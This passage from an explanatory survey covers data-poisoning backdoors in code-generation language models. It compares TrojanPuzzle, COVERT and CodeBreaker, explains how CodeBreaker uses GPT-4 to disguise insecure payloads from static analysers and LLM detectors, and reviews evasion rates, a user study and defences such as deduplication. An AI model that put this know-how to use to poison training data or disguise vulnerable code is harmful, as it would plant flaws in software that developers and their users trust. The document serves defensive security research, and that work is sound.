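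It is also unclear how much of the success came from copying from the prompt. The planted text left out part of each payload, but the complete payloads occur in ordinary public code. The path-traversal payload is common enough that CodeGen had probably seen it in training before the experiment. A model that has learned to start a familiar call can complete it from that earlier training, without using the import statement. Removing the missing part from the test prompts and measuring how far the success rate falls could separate the two explanations, but Aghakhani and colleagues report no such test. The much rarer web-page payload is a better test of copying, and TrojanPuzzle did worse on it.

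### The programmer has to supply the missing part

The model can copy the missing word only if it appears in the prompt. Aghakhani and colleagues counted how many relevant files in their collection contained that word in a usable place.

| Task | Relevant files | Files with the missing part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering a web page | 1,345 | 1,319 | 98.07% |
| Loading structured data | 862 | 792 | 91.88% |
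| Sending a requested file | 88 | 77 | 87.5% |
| Querying a database | 249 | 93 | 37.35% |

The first three shares are high because Python programs normally have to import a library function before using it, and the missing part in these tasks appears in an import statement that most of the files need. The database task had no equivalent, so the attack had to rely on a detail that only about a third of the files contained.

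The attack may work less often in real programming than these counts suggest. The test prompts came from finished files, which already had their import statements at the top. If a programmer writes the function first and adds the import afterwards, the model has nothing to copy when it makes the suggestion. The models in these tests could also read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so in a long file the import statement could be out of range.

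The attack also doesn't suit every flaw. When the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper in 2024, its reviewers noted that TrojanPuzzle is "not universal". They said they had asked for an example involving improper input validation, which the researchers could not provide. Aghakhani and colleagues accepted the general point, but said they had found no suitable real code for that flaw and did not want to invent examples.

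Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, recreated the attack on newer models with about 7 billion parameters, but had to leave out one of their three flaws because the method did not fit it. They describe TrojanPuzzle as difficult to trigger, which is fair for the database task but not for the web-page task, where nearly every relevant file contains the missing part. The dependence on the prompt can even help the attacker. The paper's scanner tries to recover the payload from a poisoned model, and when they gave it the payload's first token, it failed on only two of 84 models. Both were TrojanPuzzle models, and their output had reused a word from the prompt.

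## Can a language model disguise insecure code from vulnerability detectors?

Yan and colleagues presented the CodeBreaker attack at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. They had GPT-4 rewrite insecure code so that it looked different but did the same thing, then planted the payload in training files as working code.

A model trained on insecure code that was rewritten to evade detectors also suggests the rewritten version, so scanning its suggestions works less well than it does against COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. Deleting comments from the training data has no effect on the attack.

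### Rewriting until the detectors stop flagging

Yan and colleagues started with flaws that vulnerability detectors recognised. They had GPT-4 rewrite the code containing each flaw, ran the detectors on the rewritten versions, and kept those that passed, preferring the ones closest to the original code.

They used three static analysers for this selection: Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code. They held back two others, CodeQL and SonarCloud, to test whether the disguise also worked on tools that weren't used to create it. This is the more realistic test, because an attacker usually doesn't know which analyser the victim runs. Getting ten versions past the first three analysers took an average of 3.0 to 4.2 rounds of rewriting, depending on the flaw.

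A language model could still detect insecure code that had passed the scanners, so Yan and colleagues added a second stage. In it, GPT-4 disguised the code further, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as the detector.

To test whether the attack needed a language model, Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with 20 standard rewrites from a published catalogue, which a program applied at random. They tested both methods on three flaws: rendering a web page without the usual protection, turning off the check of a server's security certificate, and accepting network connections from anywhere. CodeQL missed 61.8%, 79.4% and 100% of GPT-4's versions, compared with 12.9%, 2.0% and 0% of the catalogue's. These shares cover all generated versions, including those that failed the selection. For two of the flaws, none of the catalogue's versions passed all five scanners, and for the third, two of 102 did. Yan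 and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's wider knowledge of the programming language and its ability to change only the part of the code that a rule examines.

### No analyser can be right about every program

Whether code is insecure depends on what it does when it runs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that no program can correctly decide such a question for every possible program. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

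A kitchen example shows why:

```python
def breakfast():
    mystery()
    boil_egg(minutes=70)
```

Suppose that `mystery` does no cooking. Then `breakfast` overcooks an egg exactly when `mystery` finishes, because otherwise `breakfast` never reaches its last line. If someone had a perfect checker for overcooked eggs, they could find out whether any program finishes by putting that program in place of `mystery` and running the checker on `breakfast`. But Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another program finishes, so the perfect egg checker can't exist. The same argument works for other behaviours, including insecure ones.

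Every analyser must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a flaw or fail to reach an answer, and its designers can choose which. An analyser that can't determine how long the egg boils could treat any time as possible and issue a warning. If it always does this, it will miss no overcooked eggs but will also warn about many good recipes. An analyser that warns only when it detects a bad time will raise fewer false alarms but miss more overcooked eggs.

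The theorem rules out a fixed set of rules that catches every possible version of the insecure code without false alarms, but it doesn't explain why any particular disguise works. Many individual programs are easy to analyse, and CodeBreaker's payloads are only a few lines long. They passed the scanners because the scanners' rules were narrow, and a better rule or a different detector could catch the same code.

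### What the rules take for granted

Yan and colleagues studied how Semgrep detects 247 flaws and sorted its methods into three kinds. Each kind relies on an assumption about how a flaw looks.

String matching looks for specific text, such as a network address that accepts connections from anywhere, and depends on the text appearing in its usual form. Constant analysis checks a value, such as a setting that turns off a security check, and depends on the analyser being able to work out the value. Dataflow analysis follows data through the program, and depends on the analyser recognising where the data starts, where it ends up and how it gets there. If code does the same thing in a way that doesn't meet the relevant condition, the analyser doesn't flag it. According to Yan and colleagues, even minor changes could be enough.

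Vulnerability detectors based on language models can depend on how code looks, even though they don't follow written rules. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that these detectors rely heavily on regularities in names, layout and how code represents data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which detectors lost accuracy when researchers only renamed variables, reordered code or changed its formatting. The problem persists in current systems. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the mean success rate of AI agents fell from 32.8% on original code to 20.4% on rewritten code.

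The 2025 obfuscation study also found that some changes made vulnerabilities easier to detect, because they removed details that had misled the model. An attacker therefore can't assume that stranger-looking code is harder to detect, which helps explain why CodeBreaker tests each version against real detectors.

### Results on 15 flaws

Yan and colleagues evaluated the rewrites on 15 flaws, five for each kind of rule. They produced 50 versions of each flaw to evade static analysers. All 750 versions passed the three scanners, but this was guaranteed because the same scanners were used to select them. Some passes were also uninformative because the scanner had no rule for the flaw. They note that Bandit lacked a rule for five of the flaws, Snyk Code for three and SonarCloud for two.

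CodeQL is the most informative test because it had a rule for all 15 flaws. It caught 46 of the 750 versions, or about 6%. It missed every version of eight flaws and caught some versions of the other seven. It did best on a flaw in which a program automatically trusts an unfamiliar server, where it caught 19 versions and missed the other 62%. It missed 82% of the versions in which an encryption key is too short. SonarCloud caught five of the 650 versions for which it had a rule.

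The researchers submitted the disguised code ten times to the language-model detectors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because their answers to the same question can vary. GPT-3.5 missed the flaw in 146 of 150 reviews, and GPT-4 missed it in 129. The table gives averages calculated from the published results.

| Kind of rule | Versions that passed CodeQL | GPT-4 reviews that missed the flaw | Similarity to original, disguised from static analysers | Similarity to original, disguised from GPT-4 |
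|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataflow analysis | 94.8% | 68% | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Constant analysis | 96.0% | 90% | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| String matching | 90.8% | 100% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| All 15 flaws | 93.9% | 86% | 0.76 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 did best on the dataflow flaws. Perhaps a flaw that depends on how several parts of a program interact leaves more evidence than a single bad value does, but five flaws per group are too few to be sure.

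Reviewing code repeatedly could be a simple way to catch more disguised flaws. GPT-4 recognised six of the 15 in at least one of its ten reviews, so a defender who reviewed code ten times and acted on any warning would have caught those six. Repeated reviews would also produce more false alarms.

### Better evasion costs resemblance

The similarity scores in the table compare the abstract syntax trees of the original and rewritten code. If d is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

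S = 1 − d.

Identical code scores 1. For the web-page flaw, the version that evaded the static analysers had a distance of 0.12 and a score of 0.88. Evading GPT-4 took further changes with a distance of 0.13, lowering the score to 0.75. Yan and colleagues also made a version for ChatGPT, whose web interface sometimes caught payloads that GPT-4 missed through its API. That version scored 0.69.

Other flaws needed much heavier disguise. Across the 15 flaws, average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.92 for versions that evaded static analysers, and from 0.24 to 0.75 for versions that evaded GPT-4. Loading structured data from an untrusted source had the lowest score. Versions that evaded GPT-4 scored lower than those that evaded GPT-3.5 for 12 of the flaws, and the same for the other three.

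Stronger detectors seem to have forced larger changes to the code, but the size of the difference depends partly on the set-up. Yan and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to change the original code more when it was also the detector, so some of the extra changes may not have been needed to evade detection.

Resemblance matters to the attacker because odd-looking code may attract a reviewer's attention. The score is only a rough measure of how odd the code looks. It counts changes to the tree regardless of how strange they are, so one bizarre expression can score better than several natural ones. It also depends on how much surrounding code the comparison includes, since the same edit makes up a smaller share of a longer piece.

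### Does the disguised code still work?

A disguise is useless if it removes the flaw or breaks the program. Even "semantic-preserving transformations", rewrites meant to leave a program's behavior unchanged, can do this. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 39 of them from four publications, checked them by hand, and found that 23 changed what the code did.

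CodeBreaker selected versions of the code by whether detectors flagged them and how closely they resembled the original, but neither criterion measures whether the code still behaves as before. GPT-4 was told to preserve the behaviour, but some of the 750 versions might have passed the scanners because they no longer contained a working flaw. The pass rates for static analysers are therefore best read as upper limits on the rate of successful disguise.

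The evidence is better for the payloads that Yan and colleagues actually planted. They fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on as many files as Aghakhani and colleagues had used, and manually checked its suggestions. The model made 3,600 suggestions for each payload, ten for each of 40 prompts at each of three temperatures and three epochs.

| Flaw | Payload disguised from | Suggestions related to the payload | Share of those that worked |
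|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected web page | Static analysers | 1,291 | 97.2% |
| Unprotected web page | GPT-4 | 1,368 | 98.2% |
| Unprotected web page | ChatGPT | 1,007 | 84.6% |
| Certificate check turned off | Static analysers | 1,234 | 96.1% |
| Certificate check turned off | GPT-4 | 1,099 | 92.9% |
| Certificate check turned off | ChatGPT | 984 | 88.6% |

The percentages cover only suggestions in which the model had already begun to write something like the payload. Working payloads for the web-page flaw made up about 35%, 37% and 24% of all 3,600 suggestions. The prompts also contained an added text trigger. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues used an ordinary trigger context, which is closer to a real attack.

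The payload designed to evade ChatGPT failed most often for both flaws. It was longer, and the researchers had limited each suggestion to 128 tokens, so the model sometimes reached the limit before finishing the payload. Raising the limit to 256 improved the success rate. In other failures, the model filled in the wrong name or used a word from the payload to start unrelated code. Heavy disguise therefore has a second drawback for the attacker, because a longer and less familiar payload is harder for the model to reproduce.

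For the web-page flaw, the CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters produced two of the three payloads for more prompts than the smaller model did. After three epochs, it produced the payload at least once for 20 of the 40 prompts with the version for static analysers, 23 with the version for GPT-4 and 16 with the version for ChatGPT, compared with 18, 19 and 18 for the smaller model. The poisoning did not noticeably reduce the smaller model's ability to predict ordinary code. Its perplexity after three epochs was 2.84 or 2.85 with the text trigger, compared with 2.88 for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

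### What counted as evasion

In the tests on 15 flaws, Yan and colleagues counted a success when the warning about the original flaw disappeared, even if the detector gave a different warning. In one of their examples, GPT-4 reported a path-traversal flaw in the disguised web-page payload, and they counted this as evasion because it was the wrong flaw. This is a sensible way to measure whether a detector correctly identifies a flaw, but a developer cleaning training data would probably delete the file after any warning.

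The researchers examined this more closely on 30 randomly selected flaws. They ran all five static analysers with their full sets of security rules, and the rewritten code set off no new warnings. GPT-4's results were less clean:

| GPT-4's response to the rewritten code | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported no vulnerability | 25 |
| Missed the disguised flaw but reported another one already in the code | 2 |
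| Raised a new kind of warning | 3 |

Yan and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, which gives an evasion rate of 90%. If the defender discards any code that GPT-4 flags for any reason, only the first row counts as a success, and the rate is 83%. Both figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers designed these versions specifically to evade GPT-4. They also told it to report only confirmed vulnerabilities, which probably made it less likely to report suspected ones.

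The three new warnings were mostly about language features that the disguise used. To test whether GPT-4 had detected the insecure code or was just flagging those features, Yan and colleagues collected 40 harmless snippets, 20 for each of two features. GPT-4 flagged all 20 snippets with one feature and 13 of the 20 with the other, so its warnings were poor evidence that it had detected the disguised vulnerability.

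They could still be useful for filtering, because a false alarm would only remove one file from a large training set, whereas in an editor it wastes the programmer's time. A developer could discard every file that GPT-4 flags for these features if the features are rare enough in ordinary code, but Yan and colleagues didn't measure how common they are.

Language models that had no part in creating the disguise provide a fairer test of it. Meta's Llama-3, with 70 billion parameters, missed 29 of the 30 rewritten flaws (96.7%), and Google's Gemini Advanced missed 25 (83.3%). Both caught the one that turned off a certificate check. Gemini Advanced was better at analysing one technique that GPT-4 had used often, which probably explains its successes.

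However, Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the undisguised flaws these two models could recognise. If Llama-3 would have missed some of them anyway, its 96.7% overstates the disguise's effect. The results also apply only to detectors from 2024. In a 2026 study, Yan and colleagues made new rewrites of the same 15 flaws, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 recognised most of them, including versions designed to evade GPT-4.

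## How far does each method evade detection?

Whether an attack evades detection depends on what the detector can recognise and whether the defender checks the training data, the model's suggestions or both. COVERT and TrojanPuzzle hide their payloads only in the training data, while CodeBreaker also disguises its payload in the model's suggestions.

The table combines results from Aghakhani and colleagues, the 2024 CodeBreaker paper by Yan and colleagues, and the 2026 study by Yan and colleagues. "Should" marks an outcome that follows from how the attack works but that none of the three papers measured. "Not tested" means none of them reports a test.

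| Check | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle | CodeBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser on training data | Caught | Should evade | Should evade | Mostly evades (CodeQL missed 93.9%) |
| Signature search for the original payload | Should be caught | Should be caught | Should evade if the search is for the whole payload | Should evade |
| Static analyser on suggested code | Caught | Caught | Caught | Should mostly evade, as in training data |
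| Language models of 2024 | Caught | Caught in suggestions | Caught in suggestions | Mostly evades (GPT-4 missed 86%) |
| Language models of 2026 | Caught in suggestions | Caught in suggestions | Mostly caught in suggestions | Mostly caught (GPT-5 mini found 94.67%) |
| Human review | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | All ten participants kept a payload |

The language-model results for COVERT and TrojanPuzzle apply to the code a model suggests. Yan and colleagues also count both attacks' planted files as detectable by GPT-4, but their printed examples show GPT-4 reviewing the payload as working code. A detector might treat the same lines as harmless documentation if they were in a docstring. The 2026 results for the three older attacks come from CodeScan, a scanner for poisoned models that uses GPT-5 mini to check the code those models produce.

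A signature search can find CodeBreaker's payload once the defender knows the disguised version. An attacker could respond by planting several versions, which Yan and colleagues tried with 420 insecure files divided equally among three versions of the web-page payload. At the highest temperature, the model produced 59 suggestions containing one version, 43 containing another and 17 containing the third. A defender who searched for only one version would therefore have left working poison in the data. But the experiment used three times as many insecure files as their main test, and they did not retrain the model with one version removed.

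### A direct comparison on one flaw

Yan and colleagues ran all four attacks on the web-page flaw under the same conditions. They made seven insecure copies of each of 20 original files and added the secure originals, for the usual total of 160 planted files. The trigger was a short added text. The smaller CodeGen model generated ten suggestions for each of 40 prompts, and the researchers reported results at the temperature that produced the most insecure suggestions.

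The averages in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Attack | Insecure suggestions out of 400 after one, two and three epochs | Prompts with at least one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 154, 162, 154 | 54.2% |
| COVERT | 25, 29, 32 | 22.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 14, 37, 45 | 28.3% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from static analysers | 178, 138, 123 | 55.0% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from GPT-4 | 185, 141, 141 | 51.7% |
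| CodeBreaker, disguised from ChatGPT | 118, 101, 95 | 48.3% |

CodeBreaker's two main versions did about as well as SIMPLE on this flaw, so the disguise weakened the attack little. The researchers report that static analysers or GPT-4 could detect every insecure suggestion from SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. They count all of CodeBreaker's suggestions as undetected.

That second count overstates the attack's success because it treats each version as having evaded the detector it was designed for. The version for static analysers was not designed to evade GPT-4, and the version for GPT-4 did not always work. GPT-4 detected the web-page flaw in two of its ten reviews of the disguised payload, so a defender who used it to scan suggestions would probably have caught some of the insecure ones.

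When the trigger was text, the poisoned models rarely suggested the payload without it, at most seven times in 400 for any attack. They did so more often when the trigger was an unrelated import line. After one epoch, the models poisoned with CodeBreaker's two main versions gave 73 and 80 insecure suggestions to prompts without that line. By the third epoch, the numbers had fallen to 15 and 12. A developer who tested either model on ordinary web-page code after one epoch could have noticed the problem without knowing the trigger.

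### Why did COVERT do so badly?

In the new test, COVERT produced less than a fifth as many insecure suggestions as SIMPLE, although the two were almost level in the original study. Part of the difference arises because the original study used another measure, attack@10. By that measure, the gap in the new test is smaller but still large, with COVERT at 22.5% and SIMPLE at 54.2%.

The choice of flaw matters more. The original figures were averages over four flaws, and the web-page flaw was the hardest for every attack. When Yan and colleagues repeated their comparison on two other flaws, COVERT's results were much closer to SIMPLE's. The table shows the average share of insecure suggestions when the attacks used a text trigger.

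| Attack | Unprotected web page | Certificate check turned off | Connections accepted from anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 39.2% | 39.2% | 43.5% |
| COVERT | 7.2% | 33.5% | 34.8% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 8.0% | 39.6% | 1.9% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from static analysers | 36.6% | 34.8% | 43.9% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from GPT-4 | 38.9% | 32.1% | 31.2% |

Aghakhani and colleagues attributed the difficulty of the web-page flaw to the rarity of its payload, and the new data partly support this explanation. Of the 432,243 files from which Yan and colleagues drew their clean training data, 10 contained the web-page payload and 471 contained the certificate payload. But only 24 contained the network payload, and COVERT still did well on it.

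The form of the payload may explain this better, though with only three flaws to compare, this is a guess. The certificate and network payloads change one setting in a common call, while the web-page payload replaces a familiar call with a different construction of several lines. SIMPLE's planted files contain that construction as working code. COVERT's contain it only in docstrings, so the model has to transfer more from docstrings to code than it does for the other two payloads.

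COVERT's results also depended on the trigger. On the web-page flaw, its average was 7.2% with the text trigger, 16.8% with an import that web programmers normally use, and 25.2% with an unrelated import line. SIMPLE stayed between 39% and 43% with all three.

The two teams may also have built the attack differently. Aghakhani and colleagues put the entire planted file in a docstring, because if only the payload were there, the model would learn to write it only in docstrings. Yan and colleagues describe COVERT as embedding the insecure snippets in comments or docstrings, which leaves open whether they moved the surrounding code too. If they did not, their version would have been weaker than the original.

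TrojanPuzzle's results varied even more. On the certificate flaw, it did slightly better than every other attack, partly because the researchers designed the test so that the trigger contained the missing part of the payload. On the network flaw, the model usually copied the missing value without its quotation marks, which made the code invalid. Counting those broken suggestions would raise the attack's average from 1.9% to 21.3%.

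### The rerun with an ordinary trigger context

The text trigger came from the original 2023 version of the TrojanPuzzle paper. In January 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues released a revision that used an ordinary trigger context instead. Yan and colleagues then repeated their web-page test in this more realistic form, using 16 insecure copies of each of ten files and leaving out the secure originals.

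With 50 suggestions per prompt, CodeBreaker succeeded on an average of 39.17% of prompts (47 of 120 results) with its version for static analysers, 38.33% (46 of 120) with its GPT-4 version and 40.83% (49 of 120) with its ChatGPT version. The three versions performed almost equally well. SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle also produced insecure suggestions in the rerun, but the detectors could still catch those suggestions.

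With the text trigger, CodeBreaker got the model to suggest insecure code for about half of the prompts, using only ten suggestions per prompt. The realistic version, triggered by ordinary web code, did worse even with fifty. A distinctive phrase is easier for the model to associate with the payload, because ordinary web code also appears in clean files that use the secure function. The planted files also differed between the two tests, so the trigger may not account for the whole drop.

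### Does scanning the suggestions settle the matter?

Yan and colleagues argue that COVERT and TrojanPuzzle fail in practice because a scanner can examine the model's suggestions and discard the insecure ones. Aghakhani and colleagues had already argued that an attacker can also steer a model towards code that is unwanted but secure, so developers need defences against data poisoning itself.

That reply is a weak defence of COVERT and TrojanPuzzle as ways of hiding a payload. If a payload has no security flaw, a static analyser won't flag it in the training data either, so the attacker can leave it in working code, as SIMPLE does. Hiding code in docstrings helps against a static analyser mainly when the code is insecure, and then an analyser can catch it later, when the model suggests it.

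Aghakhani and colleagues also come close to accepting the defence when they conclude by recommending either more resilient training methods or rigorous testing of suggestions before they reach programmers. The two teams therefore disagree more about whether scanning is enough than about whether it is useful.

Scanning suggestions can miss insecure code. Yan and colleagues chose flaws that analysers had rules for, so the perfect detection rate they report for the older attacks would not carry over to a flaw that no rule covers. They also do not report how often the same detectors would have flagged the model's secure suggestions.

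### Newer language models recognise most disguised code

CodeBreaker's advantage depends on detectors failing to recognise its payload. Yan and colleagues (2026) retested this with 300 newly disguised samples of the 15 flaws from the CodeBreaker paper. For each flaw, GPT-4 produced ten samples meant to evade static analysers and ten meant to evade GPT-4 itself.

The researchers tested each detector on the samples with and without a hint. Without one, the detector could report up to three vulnerabilities. For the hint, they named the flaw and asked whether the code contained it. The table gives the share of samples in which each detector recognised the flaw.

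| Detector | Made to evade static analysers, no hint | With hint | Made to evade GPT-4, no hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% | 67.33% | 12.00% | 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% | 100.00% | 94.67% | 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% | 99.33% | 88.67% | 100.00% |

GPT-4's 12% is close to its result from 2024, when it recognised the flaw in 14% of its reviews. But comparing GPT-4's rate with GPT-5 mini's 94.67% exaggerates the progress between the two models, because GPT-4 had helped to select samples that it could not detect. The samples made for static analysers allow a fairer comparison, since neither language model helped select them. GPT-5 mini found 142 of those 150 samples without a hint and GPT-4 found 54, so the improvement is still large.

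In 2024, Llama-3 and Gemini Advanced also missed most of the disguised flaws, although neither was used to create the disguises. The older payloads therefore exploited more than a peculiarity of GPT-4, but they have lost much of their effectiveness against later models.

GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5 mini without a hint, but missed only one of the 300 samples with one. This suggests that it could usually follow the disguised code but, when given no hint, sometimes reported other problems or treated the flaw as not worth reporting. On the samples made for GPT-4, it did worst on three flaws, including the disabled certificate check, finding each in six of ten samples, but it found them in all ten when asked directly.

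GPT-5 mini missed eight of the samples made to evade static analysers, including six of the ten that contained the web-page flaw. It found the same flaw in all ten samples made to evade GPT-4, even though these were more heavily disguised. The heavier disguise may have made the relevant lines stand out, but ten samples per group are too few to establish that.

Yan and colleagues also checked the code from several poisoned models with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another company's open-weight model, which a defender can run locally. It also recognised the payloads, but each check took about three times as long as with GPT-5 mini.

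### The benchmark does not measure false alarms

All 300 samples were vulnerable, so a detector that answered "yes" to every hinted question would have scored 100%. This makes the hinted results hard to interpret. The results without a hint are more informative because the detector had to name the right flaw, but it had three chances to do so.

False alarms matter because planted files are rare. Suppose a detector catches 94.67% of planted files and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones (the 5% is invented for illustration). In a set of 80,000 files with 160 planted, it would catch about 151 of the planted files and flag 3,992 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged files would be planted.

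The closest evidence is another result from the same study, in which CodeScan, using GPT-5 mini to detect vulnerabilities, wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models. These errors are counted per model, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for individual files or suggestions. Yan and colleagues attribute them mainly to the detector, which sometimes mistook invalid or harmless code for vulnerable code.

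They also had to tell GPT-5 mini to ignore one common way of opening a network connection, because clean models often suggested it and it technically met the definition of the flaw. In such cases, whether an alarm counts as false depends partly on how strictly the defender defines insecure code.

### Attackers can use newer models too

The benchmark tested disguises made with GPT-4, but an attacker can use a newer model. Yan and colleagues tried this once, on the web-page payload, using GPT-5 both to write the disguise and as the detector. They then showed the disguised code to three models and asked each to report the most important vulnerability it could confirm.

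GPT-5.6-sol reported no vulnerability. Its reasoning correctly described what the disguised code did but did not treat the behaviour as a confirmed flaw. The failure was therefore one of judgement. Asking directly about the flaw might have produced a different answer, but the researchers did not report trying this.

They also count GPT-5 nano's and GPT-5 mini's answers as misses because both named the wrong vulnerability. This seems too strict for GPT-5 mini, which correctly described untrusted input reaching the template and reported template injection, as GPT-5 had for the undisguised payload. GPT-5 nano warned about the disguise. A defender who discarded all flagged code would have caught the payload with either model.

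A single payload can show that evading some newer models is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The static analysers may also have changed. The 2026 study did not rerun the five scanners from 2024 on the disguised samples, so it is unclear whether updated rules would catch more of them.

### Would a programmer notice?

Yan and colleagues also tested whether people would accept CodeBreaker's suggestions. They invited ten programmers to a laboratory and asked them to complete two tasks with a code model in their editor. The participants averaged 5.7 years of programming experience, and six had security experience. They could search the web but not consult other language models, and did not know that the study was about insecure code.

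In the first task, participants built a web page that displayed product categories from another site. The poisoned model's suggestion contained two payloads, one that introduced the web-page flaw and one that turned off the certificate check. In the second task, participants completed a simple chat server with help from a clean model.

Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one payload unchanged. The tenth made small edits because they were generally dissatisfied with the quality of code from such tools, but left the insecure part in place. This is reasonable evidence that programmers can overlook disguised insecure code when they are focused on making a program work.

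Yan and colleagues counted eight of ten participants as accepting the poisoned model's code and seven of ten as accepting the clean model's. A chi-squared test gave 0.27, below the 5.02 needed for a significant difference. In the paper, they concluded that there was not enough evidence of a difference, while in their conference slides they stated that the acceptance rates were similar.

The slides' conclusion is too strong for a study of this size. Seven people accepted the clean model's code, and the test would have found a significant difference only if two or fewer had accepted the poisoned model's. The published statistic also matches a test for two separate groups, although the same ten people used both models.

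A more basic problem with the design is that every participant used the poisoned model first, on the web task, and the clean model second, on the chat server. Participants may have become more or less careful over time, or found one task easier to check. Either effect could have hidden a real difference between the models. The study could have separated these effects from the effect of the model by having half the participants use the models in the opposite order and by using both models for each task.

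The comparison between participants with and without security experience is even weaker. All four without it accepted the poisoned code, as did five of the six with it. The groups differ by only one person's decision, so the study cannot show whether security experience helps.

The study also cannot show that the disguise made people more likely to accept the code, because no participant saw the same flaws undisguised. SIMPLE's undisguised payload might have been accepted just as often. The 2026 paper by Yan and colleagues nevertheless cites the study as showing that disguised payloads evade human inspection. The screenshot from the experiment shows the lighter disguise made for static analysers, and programmers might be more suspicious of the stranger-looking versions made for GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

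## Can poisoned files be found before training?

A scanner can remove planted files before training only if it detects the payload. Other methods look for repeated files, suspicious origins, unusual activity inside a model, or code that a simple language model predicts poorly.

Newer and larger models still need clean data. *SafeTune* (2026) reports fine-tuning two models, with 13 and 14 billion parameters, to write chip designs. Without data cleaning, the planted backdoors succeeded 96% and 94% of the time.

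### Removing near-duplicates

Developers already remove copies from training data because doing so tends to improve the model. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) describes two common steps. The developer first keeps one copy of each set of identical files, then looks for files that are nearly identical, which in that project meant a Jaccard similarity above 0.85. This is the share of their contents that two files have in common:

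J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of short pieces of text in each file. If two recipes contain 100 different pieces each and share 90 of them, there are 110 different pieces in total and the similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82.

A set of 80,000 files contains about 3.2 billion pairs, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns every piece of text into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number from each file. The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with other hash functions gives each file a short signature. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which cleans web text, uses signatures of 112 numbers divided into 14 bands of eight. It compares two documents further only if all eight numbers match in at least one band, which happens with probability

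1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

This is about 92% for documents with a similarity of 0.8, but only 5% for a similarity of 0.5. The program then groups sufficiently similar documents and keeps one from each group.

Removing exact duplicates would have eliminated most of the poison in the main experiments. For SIMPLE and COVERT, the 160 planted files were identical copies of ten originals, so only ten files would have remained. However, Aghakhani and colleagues removed duplicates only before adding the planted files, so they did not measure how well ten files would have worked.

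The result also depends on how many near-duplicates the developer keeps. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that keeps about half of each group, starting with files from the repositories with the most stars. It would reduce ten groups of 16 planted files to about 80 files, whereas keeping one file per group would leave ten. Some developers remove duplicates only at the level of whole repositories, which leaves many copied files behind. *OpenCoder* (2024) applied file-level removal to Python data that had already gone through repository-level removal and found that about 68% of the remaining data was duplicated.

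An attacker can evade deduplication by making the copies less alike or by starting from more originals. Making the copies less alike is harder if the pipeline ignores comments when comparing files, as *Code2Doc* (2025) does, but the pipeline must still compare docstrings because COVERT's planted files are almost entirely docstrings. Using 160 different originals would avoid the check altogether. Removing duplicates takes little effort and is still worth doing, but it stops only attackers who take neither step.

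Comparing files with a likely victim's code doesn't help either. Schuster and colleagues tried this on attacks aimed at particular repositories, using a program that detects copied code. On average, it matched 42 lines between the victim's files and the attacker's, and 46 between the victim's files and a random selection of training files.

### Checking where files come from

A developer can also judge a file by its origin. The archive built by Tu and colleagues records each file's repository, location and version, along with the repository's owner, dates and stars. If someone finds one planted file, the developer can use these records to remove everything else from the same owner. The records are less useful before then, because they don't establish whether an owner is honest.

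Minimum requirements for popularity and activity can exclude new or obscure repositories. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on ByteDance's code models, took its data on how code changes over time only from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies that other users make to work on), 100 recorded changes and 100 days of maintenance. These requirements were meant to select good code. A patient attacker could meet them, although a long history of activity takes more effort to fake than a few hundred stars.

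The size of a repository is a weak sign of poisoning. The 800 or more files that Schuster and colleagues planted for each attack contained about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories were that large. But excluding all repositories above that size would remove about 42% of the code in the training set, and an attacker could spread the files over several smaller repositories. The later attacks, with only 160 files, would be even less conspicuous.

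Developers who use somebody else's dataset may not be able to check its origins. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), no widely adopted standard requires the creators of code datasets to record or screen for known vulnerabilities or malicious payloads. Developers must therefore trust the provider or run their own checks.

The strictest policy is to use only code from trusted sources. This is realistic for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own software, but not for one that needs billions of public files. A compromise is to mix trusted code with untrusted code. In experiments with poisoned text, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that adding clean data could weaken the attack if the defender had enough of it.

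### Looking for outliers inside a model

A model represents each file internally as a list of numbers, or vector. Two detection methods use these vectors to look for planted files. Both require the defender to train a model on the suspect data, then remove the suspicious files and train a new model on the rest.

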